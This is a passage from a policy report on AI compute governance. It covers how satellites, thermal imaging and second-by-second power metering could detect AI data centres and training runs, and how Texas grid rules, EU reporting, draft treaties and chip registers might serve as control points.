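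Images of cooling equipment can also give a good estimate of a site's size. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure. Where another estimate was available, Epoch AI's cooling model gave between 77 and 118 per cent of it. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so errors at new sites could be larger. It once mistook the type of cooling at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus and arrived at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

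Some large buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, including those built to Amazon's standard design, which can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

### The 10 MW limit

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a site must be before it can be told apart from ordinary buildings by satellite. They compare the cooling equipment at sites of different sizes with that of other buildings, assuming at first that the owner doesn't try to hide the site. The last column of the table gives their range for the number of data centres of all kinds worldwide, which they take from a 2023 study that probably missed many Chinese sites.

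| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Other buildings that have it | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly very large buildings | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | 1,325–30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 |

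A 10 MW site stands out because its cooling plant is unusually large for its building. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, but cooling towers are common only on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings. Searching for cooling towers alone would still leave too many candidates, since 3 per cent of a million buildings is 30,000. But the towers at a 10 MW data centre also stand on the ground in tall arrays, unlike the smaller rooftop units on some commercial buildings.

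The cooling equipment of a 1 MW data centre could be mistaken for a hotel's. A 0.1 MW data centre fits inside a 12-metre container, with nothing on the outside to show what it is.

The 10 MW limit is based on a single test of Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a tool for recognising data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test doesn't establish the smallest site satellites can detect, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

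A high success rate on known data centres also doesn't show how many other buildings the classifier would flag by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. Analysts could rule out many of them with sharper images, but checking each one would take time.

More computing also fits below the limit as chips become more efficient. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need little enough power to fall in the gap in Clymer's sample. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, the capacity that fits below any fixed power limit will double roughly every two years.

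### Gigawatt campuses and their turbines

The sites that companies are building in response to scarce power are far above this 10 MW limit. Colossus 2 can already supply its computers with about 125 times that much power, and Amazon's permit at GW Ranch allows for about 500 times the limit. Epoch AI equates 1 GW with the electricity use of around a million American homes, so 10 MW would supply about 10,000. If a training run were split across linked campuses, each campus would still have hundreds of megawatts, far more than the limit.

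Analysts can also look for on-site turbines, whose exhaust stacks appear from above as circles next to square air filters, usually in neat rows. At Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI could estimate the site's power from its gas turbines as well as from its substations and cooling units. At Colossus 2, it saw connected turbines and completed battery facilities in satellite images, according to TechSpot. This was evidence that the site had power as well as buildings.

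Residents of Memphis used aerial photographs to check what xAI had installed at Colossus 1. Photographs from a flight in March 2025 show 35 turbines, although the Federation of American Scientists says xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The company removed turbines after complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12. People already knew where the site was, so the photographs show how well outsiders can monitor a plant, but not how easily they could find one.

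A gas pipeline can also draw attention to a site, because its builders must clear a long strip of land. But if the site has no grid connection, analysts can't compare what they see with a utility's records.

Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They expect investigators could trace all but about a million of the world's AI chips to an owner, which gives a rough ceiling for the largest hidden cluster. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that underwater data centres would be hard to detect once running, but that their construction would be visible. They consider disguised or underground sites on land a more likely way to evade an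 agreement.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks. They would also use whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies to detect hidden sites. These methods could work even where a building looks ordinary, but their success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are.

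### Heat shows whether a site is running

Ordinary photographs are less useful once a data centre is finished, because its exterior changes little. Thermal images can help show whether it is in use. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a satellite image with 3.5-metre pixels. According to SatVu, which took the image, it shows heat from the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards of a large bitcoin mine.

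Heat can also show that a finished building is idle. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW data-centre building. Drone images from March 2026 show all its rooftop cooling equipment installed, but a thermal review concluded that the building was not operating five months after its reported opening date. SynMax and SatVu promote such monitoring, so these examples may show it at its best.

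Heat alone doesn't show that a site is used for AI, because the cooling equipment at cryptocurrency mines gives off heat too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American government figures for 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Many of them are therefore well above the size at which satellites can find a data centre. Even if analysts know that a building contains AI chips, they can't tell from a thermal image whether the chips are training a model or answering requests.

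### The rhythm of a training run

Training leaves a clearer sign in a site's electricity use. The chips work in sync and use more power while calculating than while exchanging results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls with each training step.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect this rhythm in simulated meter readings. In their model, a training step takes about a second. The chips spend 55 to 80 per cent of that time calculating, and their power use falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange. Power use during inference also fluctuates a lot in the model, but irregularly, because requests arrive at different times and the computers constantly add new ones and remove finished ones.

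The meter must take at least two readings a second (2 Hz), each averaged over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter took one reading a second, the detection rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to 33 per cent. Averaging over a full second reduced detection about as much, because each reading then combined the high and low parts of the cycle. Hourly electricity readings would not show the cycle at all.

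The rhythm also drifts during a run, because overheating or a congested network can change the pace for seconds or hours. A test that looked for one fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23 per cent of runs whose rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 Hz.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Their program divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. It measures the strength of each frequency in every frame, then looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only gradually from one frame to the next. A training run produces such a signal, while the irregular fluctuations of inference rarely do.

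The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, even with the largest drift tested. Its false-alarm rate was 1 per cent, so it would misclassify one in a hundred five-minute periods of inference as training. That rate is too high for continuous monitoring, because each site would produce about three false alarms a day (1 per cent of 288 periods), and the 99 sites on Epoch AI's map would together produce about 285.

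Combining results from many periods reduces this problem. In simulations of 2,000 days without a large training run, a combined test raised three false alarms. When an operator disguised its training, the test still caught at least 87 per cent of runs within a day. In a small-scale experiment, the most effective disguise nearly doubled the computing needed for training.

Unlike a satellite search, this method requires access to the site. Inspectors would have to choose where to put their own meter, install it and secure it against tampering. Baker and colleagues include power sensors among their six main ways to verify an agreement, but list several unsolved problems, such as predicting how much power a declared job should use. Mauricio Baker co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent endorsements of the idea.

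### What needs testing at real data centres

The most important test would put a meter outside a large cluster while it trains a model. Kimpson and colleagues plan to do this but don't yet have the equipment. Their training model, which other researchers created, uses published measurements, but those researchers could not check it precisely because power data from whole data centres are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real power readings.

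Experiments on single chips can't show whether training can be recognised from outside a building. On one Nvidia A100, the training rhythm changed power use by only about 0.4 per cent, because the chip had no others to exchange results with. Kimpson and colleagues also cite Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), who distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy by clamping a very fast probe to a chip's power cables. Their result confirms that training uses power differently from other work, but it doesn't show how much of that difference would reach a much slower meter at the edge of a building.

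Tests at real sites would also have to measure false alarms from ordinary work. Chips that process a large batch of documents overnight may run in regular cycles, and so may servers that only read users' prompts. Even the A100's power-management system produced a rhythm. Inspectors could list the known rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but they would need access to the hardware to do so.

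Inspectors also couldn't tell the size of a training run from its rhythm alone. A small, permitted run could trigger the same alarm as one above a compute threshold. To estimate the number of operations, they would need to know how much energy the run used and how efficiently its chips worked.

The largest runs may have a slower rhythm than the simulated ones. The program searches between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, but the 10 GW run that Epoch AI designed would update its model once every 4.8 seconds, or at about 0.2 Hz. Inspectors could extend the search to slower rhythms, but the program would then need longer frames.

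Changes in how models are trained could matter more. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts through inference, which may not produce a steady rhythm. The method could miss this part of training even if it detected every update to the model.

Spreading training over several campuses would not necessarily hide the rhythm. With conventional training, the sites wait for one another at every step, so meters at two linked campuses might show the same rhythm. With low-communication training, the chips within each site could still work in step, but each site might have its own rhythm. Inspectors would then need meters at more places and could find it harder to show that the sites were training the same model.

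### Would batteries or generators blur the signal?

A battery between the meter and the chips could remove the rhythm from the meter's readings by supplying extra power while the chips calculate and recharging while they exchange results. If the battery is powerful enough, the meter records a constant load. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate complete smoothing. Partial smoothing did little to hinder detection in their tests, but the detection rate fell by about half when the power system removed nearly all of the swing near the training frequency.

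Companies have good reasons besides concealment to install such batteries. xAI, for example, installed them at Colossus 1 to protect its turbines. Inspectors could still detect the rhythm of training by placing a meter between the batteries and the chips. They could also measure the batteries, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the computer racks, the meter has to go there too, and owners may be less willing to allow that.

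On-site generators should not hide the rhythm by themselves, because the chips draw power in the same pattern whatever its source. But self-powered sites have a greater need for large batteries to absorb the swings. The meter's position also matters more, because a meter on the grid connection may miss some or all of the power from the site's own generators, and an off-grid campus has no grid connection to measure.

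## What do regulators lose when a data centre leaves the grid?

A data centre that leaves the grid doesn't have to wait in the connection queue, and the utility can no longer meter its electricity use or threaten to disconnect it. It still needs fuel, land and an air pollution permit, but the records of these are scattered among companies and agencies with other concerns. Few of these organisations can stop the computers once they are running.

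### What each kind of connection reveals

The table compares three cases, using Texas rules where states differ.

| | Grid power only | Own power plant and a grid connection | Off-grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Named in the connection request | Named in the connection request | Named in air permits and land records, perhaps as a subsidiary |
| Size | Peak demand in the request | Grid share in the request, the rest only if the rules ask for it | Estimated from the generators in the air permit |
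| Opening date | Depends on approval to connect | May open earlier on its own power | Developer's statements or satellite images |
| Hourly use | Utility meter | Utility meter shows only grid power | No utility meter |
| Power to refuse or delay | Grid operator and utility | Grid operator and utility, for the grid share | Air regulator, sometimes local government |
| Power to curtail | Yes, in emergencies | Yes, but the site can switch to its own generators | None through the grid |
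| Effect of disconnection | Computers stop when backup fuel runs out | Computers keep running on the site's own power | Nothing to disconnect |

The middle case will probably be the most common among self-powered sites. At Holbrook and colleagues' 1,000 MW example, which may draw only 250 MW from the grid, the utility's meter could read close to zero for weeks while the computers ran at full power. If the utility disconnected the site, the owner would lose its backup supply but could keep all the computers running unless the generators failed.

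ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, says off-grid sites generally fall outside its connection process but may still have to register with the state's electricity regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas.

### How Texas used its queue to demand answers

In April 2026 Texas agencies asked data-centre operators about their water use, cooling, electricity demand and on-site generation. By late August only 28 companies had replied, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

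Governor Greg Abbott gave this poor response as a reason for the audit he ordered on August 3. In a two-page letter to the commission and ERCOT, Abbott (2026) attached a much stronger penalty: any project that failed to comply "must be denied connection to the Texas grid". Each data centre had to disclose:

- tax breaks and other public money it received or expected
- its projected annual and peak electricity use, and any plans to generate its own power
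- its projected water use, water sources and cooling technology
- measures to protect neighbours, such as noise controls
- who owned and controlled the project

ERCOT divided the work into two reviews. In the first, it checks whether projects of 75 MW or more belong in Batch Zero, its first group study of large loads. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that this review covers 250 to 300 of the more than 1,800 projects in the queue, with about 200 GW of demand. ERCOT had already planned to check them, but the governor's order moved the checks ahead of the study and added requirements.

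Many developers had declared that they met the entry conditions, and ERCOT can now ask them for proof. Depending on the project type, it may request purchase orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, building contracts, or a binding contract with the customer that will use the electricity. It also planned to inspect some sites due to connect before April 2027. A developer that doesn't reply, or gives materially false information, loses its place in Batch Zero, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026).

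The second review uses the governor's own questions and covers the same large projects, plus data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 25 to 75 MW. ERCOT plans milder consequences for projects that don't answer this one. It says it will compile a confidential list of them but doesn't mention disqualifying them. The questions most useful for compute governance, about ownership and on-site generation, are in this review, so it is unclear how firmly ERCOT will require answers to them.

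Neither review's published topics include chips or what the computers will be used for. An electricity customer's contract may not identify the AI developer either, because developers such as OpenAI often rent their sites.

Developers also resist some of the questions. *PGRR Comments* (2026) proposed changes to ERCOT's draft rules that would have removed a duty to disclose how a project buys its power and limited requests for commercially sensitive information. Power procurement was still on ERCOT's list in August.

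### Who had to wait, and who didn't

The audit held up some projects that were otherwise ready for approval. In August ERCOT counted 17 large data centres and cryptocurrency mines that lacked only its permission to draw power. Their planned peak demand was 6.6 GW over five years. Soon after the order, BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centres and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

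ERCOT is due to file its reports on both reviews on December 10, 2026, a week before the commission meets. ERCOT has not yet announced how many projects failed. In September it told utilities which projects it had included, subject to conditions such as passing the audit (*Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026).

The pause did not affect operating data centres, notes the law firm Linklaters. Projects of 25 to 75 MW had to answer questions but could still connect through their local utilities. In April there were 157 of these projects, averaging 56 MW. A 56 MW data centre could run roughly 30,000 H100 chips, three times the capacity at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to start missing sites.

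TechSpot reports that projects with their own power and no need for a grid connection were also exempt, but another agency may have delayed them. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reported in November that the state's environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data-centre permits. If they had stopped because of the governor's order, the order also affected companies that needed nothing from ERCOT.

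Critics thought the order too weak, and the state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called it "all hat and no cattle". Many in the industry welcomed it. *Texas’ data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support*, also by Cobler (2026), reports that policy watchers doubted it would do much to slow data-centre growth. The law firm Pillsbury expects well-funded projects to benefit if the audit clears out speculative rivals, which would explain developers' support. It also advises clients that projects with their own generation fit the state's policy better, so Texas is using its control over the grid to encourage companies to depend on it less.

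### What ERCOT can switch off under Senate Bill 6

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, a year before the audit. The law required regulators to write connection standards for loads of 75 MW or more, including financial and disclosure requirements, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). Developers must disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere in Texas. This helps ERCOT find duplicates within the state, but not a second application in Ohio.

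Large users on the Texas grid must tell its operator, ERCOT, about their backup generators and may have to cut their electricity use in a grid emergency, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. When supplies run dangerously low, ERCOT can require large users with backup generators to run them or reduce demand. If that is not enough, it orders utilities to cut customers off to prevent a wider blackout, which is called firm load shed. Large loads that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility include them in these cuts.

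These powers would do little to stop a dangerous training run. They apply only while the grid is short of power, and shortages usually last only hours. A data centre can also comply with the first kind of order by starting its generators, without stopping any chips. A developer with a full on-site power plant could probably keep training even through a blackout.

The shut-off equipment could still be useful to a government that wanted to stop a site for other reasons. Utilities would already know how to disconnect the site safely, and the owner could not argue that disconnection was technically impossible. But the government would need separate legal authority and would have to deal with any generators on the site.

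### Reporting duties that don't depend on the grid

European Union law requires data centres to report their energy and water use even if they generate their own electricity. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators with at least 500 kW of installed computing power must report to a European database every year. That threshold corresponds to roughly 500 H100-equivalents, a twentieth of the smallest capacity that satellites can reliably find.

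The reports would be a good starting point for a list of sites, but a poor way to monitor them. A yearly total can't show when a training run took place, and the database publishes combined figures, not figures for each data centre. A regulator would need access to the confidential records and would still have to ask which sites contain AI chips.

The US Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, began testing voluntary surveys of data centres in 2026, starting with a few regions, including Texas. The state's own experience suggests that many companies will ignore a survey unless they face consequences for not responding.

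Texas may introduce a permanent reporting duty. In June Abbott said large data centres should have to report their water and electricity use every year, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance* reports that he wanted the legislature to pass this and other rules in 2027. But Abbott is leaving office, so another governor will deal with the results of the audit and any new law. The law's wording will matter a great deal for compute governance, because a duty that applied only to large ERCOT customers, rather than to every large data centre, would miss off-grid sites.

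### Permits, pipelines, turbines, land and tax breaks

An off-grid gas plant needs an air permit, and the application can reveal a lot about the site. *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede* (Hester, 2026) describes how Texas approved 90 Siemens turbines for Project Matador, near Amarillo, in February 2026. A month later the developer applied to add another 5 GW. Anyone who read the files could learn the number and make of the turbines long before satellites showed much construction. But the project had no tenant yet, so the permit could not show who would use the computers or whether there would be any.

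Kathryn Guerra, a former employee of the Texas environmental regulator who now works for the campaign group Public Citizen, says in Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* that the agency grants lower-level permits quickly and often without the public knowing. Developers also ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Investigators who know where to look can still use permits that residents never heard about, as Epoch AI did with the Abilene blueprints.

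An air regulator has limited power to refuse a plant. Texas officials rejected every request to challenge Project Matador's three air permits, according to Public Citizen's *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns*. A regulator that can refuse a permit only because of pollution would have to approve a clean plant, whatever its owner planned to train there. Developers can also switch to cleaner equipment, as at Project Jupiter, or start with temporary turbines, as xAI did in Mississippi.

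Gas delivery records are the closest substitute for a utility meter. A pipeline company has to measure what it delivers, so its records could show roughly how much electricity an off-grid site was producing. The measurements would be far too infrequent to show how power use changes from second to second during training. Closing the pipeline valve would be the closest equivalent to disconnecting the site, once any stored fuel ran out. But the gas contracts are private, and different agencies oversee pipelines within Texas and those that cross state lines.

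Turbine makers often know about a project years before it opens, because buyers must order early. A government could require them to report large orders, much as some proposals would require chip sellers to report theirs. The requirement would also have to cover rentals, resales and the many suppliers of small engines.

Local governments can sometimes block a site regardless of where it gets its electricity, as Lordstown, Ohio, did with its ban. But Texas counties have very little authority over land use outside cities, and most of the state's large off-grid campuses are in rural areas. A county may be able to refuse such a campus a tax break, but not stop its construction.

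Tax breaks may be the most underrated of these controls. Texas exempts qualifying data centres from its 6.25 per cent sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and other items. Blockport, a minor outlet, reports in *Texas tells data centers to pay for grid upgrades* that the state lists 121 facilities claiming the exemption and expects it to cost $1.3 billion this year. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, losing state tax incentives costs an American data centre about three-fifths as much as a year's delay. If Texas made the exemption conditional on reporting chips and their users, few companies would refuse, and the condition would also apply to sites with no grid connection.

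Offering a tax break in return for information would work only while the tax break lasted. Inside Climate News reports that Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton has proposed repealing the state's tax incentives for data centres. Repeal would bring in more money but leave the state with less to offer in return for information.

### Could electricity be a control point for AI?

A control point is a place in the supply or operation of AI computing where an authority can observe, permit or stop it. Electricity looks like a good candidate because chips can't run without it, large sites need a lot of it, and delays in getting it are expensive.

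But American governments created their powers over electricity to keep the grid reliable and its costs fair. If ERCOT refused a connection because it thought a model was dangerous, the developer would have a strong argument that ERCOT had exceeded its authority. Current law limits even ordinary regulation of data centres. In July, the chairman of the Texas utility commission told Abbott that the commission would need new legislation to regulate the data-centre industry more comprehensively, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

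Authority over a single site is also divided. In Texas, ERCOT studies the connection, the utility builds it, the utility commission writes the rules and the environmental regulator permits the turbines. The state comptroller handles the sales-tax exemption, and federal regulators have little authority over the Texas grid. None of them has a complete record of the site. On-site generation makes the division of responsibility even less clear. In October, Farney (2026) wrote in *Data Center Private Power* that utilities and regulators were still defining the boundary between private power and continued access to the grid, including who pays for the public system that backs up a private plant.

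These authorities also cannot tell which large users are working on AI. ERCOT records them in the same category as other data centres. Power readings might reveal training, but this has not been tested at real sites.

A government could adapt these powers. Abbott's order added questions about taxes, water and ownership to a process designed for grid engineering. A legislature could add questions about the number of chips, their type and the companies that will use them. Grid officials could collect the answers and pass them to an agency that understands AI, which could judge them and decide where to look more closely.

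The size cut-off for the second Texas review is already low enough for this to be useful. A 25 MW facility can run about 13,000 H100 chips and is close to the smallest site satellites can reliably find. The cut-off would have to fall as chips become more efficient to stay useful.

Off-grid sites are the hardest part of the objection to answer, because a company that dislikes the conditions for a grid connection can buy turbines instead. How many would do so depends on what the conditions cost. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 1 GW power plant costs roughly $5 billion. Filling in a questionnaire about chips costs almost nothing by comparison, though some developers might pay a lot to keep the answers secret. But a four-month pause that left the chips and buildings of a finished 1 GW site idle would waste about $3.5 billion, more than two-thirds of the price of the power plant. A government that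 wants to learn about AI data centres through the grid should therefore ask its questions early and let construction and connection continue while it checks the answers. Texas already does this for sites of 25 to 75 MW.

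## Which rules and control points survive if computing disperses?

Controls that apply to chips or their owners lose little of their effect when computing spreads over more sites. Controls that depend on finding a building still work for a campus of hundreds of megawatts but fail for very small sites. The thresholds now in law are based on the computing used to train a model, wherever the chips are. A developer can't legally avoid them by splitting a training run across sites, though it may be able to hide the run.

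### Rules for models, sites, chips and owners

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 FLOP, about the size of a recent frontier training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes the California law's main duties as transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million.

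Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a much stricter treaty, led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have broken the ban but is well below the European threshold. Owners would also have to register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

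Baker and colleagues propose ways to check compliance with such rules, but do not set the rules. Their six layers of verification are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to detect violations on its own. Governments could start on the last three with little preparation, but the technical layers need much more development.

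The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Limit | Attaches to | If the chips spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Model | Still applies |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Model | Still applies |
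| Biden's cluster-reporting rule (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second | Site | Doesn't apply if each site is below the limit |
| Draft treaty: training ban | 10^24 FLOP | Model | Still applies |
| Draft treaty: registration | 16 H100-equivalents | Site or group of linked sites | Still applies if the sites work together |
| Baker and colleagues' six layers | Thousands of chips for several months | Owner | Still applies |
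| Chip Security Act | Advanced chips sent abroad | Chip | Still applies |

Biden's rule shows how a limit on single sites can fail. Its threshold equalled about 50,000 H100s running at their 8-bit peak, so a company with 120,000 H100s spread across three separate data centres might have had no cluster to report.

A rule that still applies can also be hard to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the European and American thresholds relied on figures reported by developers, which regulators had no independent technical means of checking. Compliance with registration limits is also hard to check. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three would require authorities to license or monitor clusters above a set size. The highest of these limits is 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 500 to 1,000 H100s depending on the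 number format. Satellites can reliably find only sites at least ten times larger than even that limit.

### New chips, hidden sites and known sites

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling new chips, finding hidden capacity and policing known sites. They expect only the search for hidden capacity to become infeasible as sites shrink.

Control of new chips depends on a few factories. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, which only three companies make. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, since nobody can yet build a secret factory capable of making such chips. A smaller limit wouldn't make the tracking itself harder.

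At a known site, inspectors could combine cameras, power readings and checks on the chips. If they were still unsure what the computers were doing, they could shut off the power. More sites would require more inspectors and more money, but each chip would be as easy to monitor as before. This holds only for specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis.

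Smaller hidden sites are harder to find, partly because they employ fewer people who might reveal them. If governments had full control of new chips, they would need to find hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. But the locations of millions of chips already sold are not publicly known.

Better algorithms make this harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, training that now needs 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit below the treaty's limit of 16 in about six years. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well as training.

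Much of the technical research concerns sites that inspectors already know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, and explicitly leaves undeclared computing out of its scope.

Inspecting known data centres can still give some protection against hidden ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that violators might develop forbidden methods in small secret data centres, then want to use them on large monitored clusters, where most of the computing is. Inspectors who reviewed the training there might recognise the new methods. This would no longer help once the small sites had enough computing to run that training themselves.

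### Five linked gigawatt campuses

Suppose one American company trains a model across five linked campuses, each with 1 GW of computing power. If the campuses were as efficient as Colossus 2 in Memphis, they would have about 5.9 million H100-equivalents in total, more than Google owned at the end of 2025. Running at 30 per cent of peak speed, they would pass California's threshold in about eight hours, and a single campus would pass it in less than two days.

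Splitting the run would therefore not keep it below any threshold in the table. Each campus would exceed even the limit in Biden's rule more than 20 times over. Satellite images would show all five campuses, and the company could hardly buy so many chips without the manufacturers knowing.

Most of the extra difficulty would be in enforcement. Inspectors would need meters and staff at every campus, and would have to add up the results to measure the whole run. If they checked only one of the five campuses, they might record a fifth of the total. An order to stop would also have to cover all five, because newer training methods let the remaining sites continue when one drops out. But the order would go to a single company with a great deal to lose by disobeying.

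The task would be harder if one of the five were abroad, because American inspectors would need the host country's permission to enter. The draft treaty deals with this by giving inspectors access in every member state. It requires members to keep their AI chips in few enough places to monitor, and to consolidate them further on request. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned.

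Scarce power could hinder this consolidation. The treaty gives countries 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared facilities, but high-voltage transformers can take five years to arrive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consolidation may take longer if countries have to build more data-centre capacity. In the meantime, inspectors could switch off the surplus chips and store them, although the owners could not use them. A tighter limit on the number of sites would be easiest to meet where large campuses already have spare power.

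### Thousands of small sites

Suppose a developer spreads its chips over thousands of sites, each too small to register. Two eight-chip H100 servers draw about 20 kW, so such a site would not stand out in satellite images or to an electricity company. The draft treaty would still forbid the network, because its definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together". The authorities would have to discover the network before they could enforce the ban.

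Rahman estimates that training spread over sites that each fall below the proposed registration limits could exceed the thresholds in the draft treaty, the EU AI Act and SB 53. In the same estimate, however, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much as at a single site, and the penalty would be steeper for larger runs. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates far beyond published experiments, and Rahman also works at MIRI, so it is not an outside test of the treaty. The largest training run over the internet documented by March 2026 used about a twentieth of the EU AI Act's computing threshold.

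Few companies would accept such a penalty just to avoid existing law, since the maximum fine under SB 53 is less than the hourly cost of a 1 GW site's chips and buildings. A ban on training would give developers a much stronger motive to evade the rules, so the strictest proposals are the most vulnerable to evasion through small sites.

Rahman considers bandwidth limits and monitoring of internet traffic unlikely to work, and recommends four other countermeasures.

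**Chip tracking.** Training across many small sites is less efficient than training at one site, so it needs more chips. The extra purchases would create more chances for detection through a register of chip owners. Financial investigators could also look for large orders split into small ones.

**Memory limits on unregistered hardware.** A rule based only on processing speed does not account for how large a model the chips can hold. Rahman proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. He calculates that this would raise the cost of an illegal run of 10^25 FLOP by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The published text of the draft treaty already includes this limit.

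**Whistleblowing.** Installing and maintaining thousands of sites takes many people, any of whom could report the operation. An American programme pays people who report financial crime 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. The Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman would extend them to illegal AI training. He expects rewards to work well against companies but poorly against a government that runs its own secret project.

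**Short-notice inspections.** Records or equipment at one site may lead inspectors to the others. Rahman advises inspectors to coordinate their visits to suspected sites, because a network may be able to keep running without a few of them.

These measures would make a large secret network expensive and risky to run, but they would do much less against a leaderless network of volunteers who openly pool their own computers.

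### Registers of chips

A chip register would record who owns each chip and where it is, from manufacture to destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as feasible in the near term, which means it needs engineering work but no scientific breakthrough. Governments can already use customs data to look for suspicious trade routes. Under the draft treaty, countries would list the location, type and number of chips in every registered cluster, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

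A register would require owners to reveal less than an inspection of their training runs would. Baker and colleagues note that information about how chips are used can include a company's models and code, which competitors would like to steal. A list of owners and sites is less valuable to competitors, but an enemy could use it to choose military targets. In response to this risk, Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent may not reassure a country like the United Arab Emirates, which is considering underground data centres after Iranian attacks.

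A register works best while a few companies make all the chips. If TSMC and its customers had to report every delivery, it would cover new production almost automatically. Chips already sold are harder to register, because their owners would have to declare them or investigators would have to find them. Scher and colleagues argue that these older chips will still matter as new production grows. The danger depends on how many chips remain unmonitored, and a million of them would be just as useful to a violator after the world total had doubled.

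### Checking where a chip is

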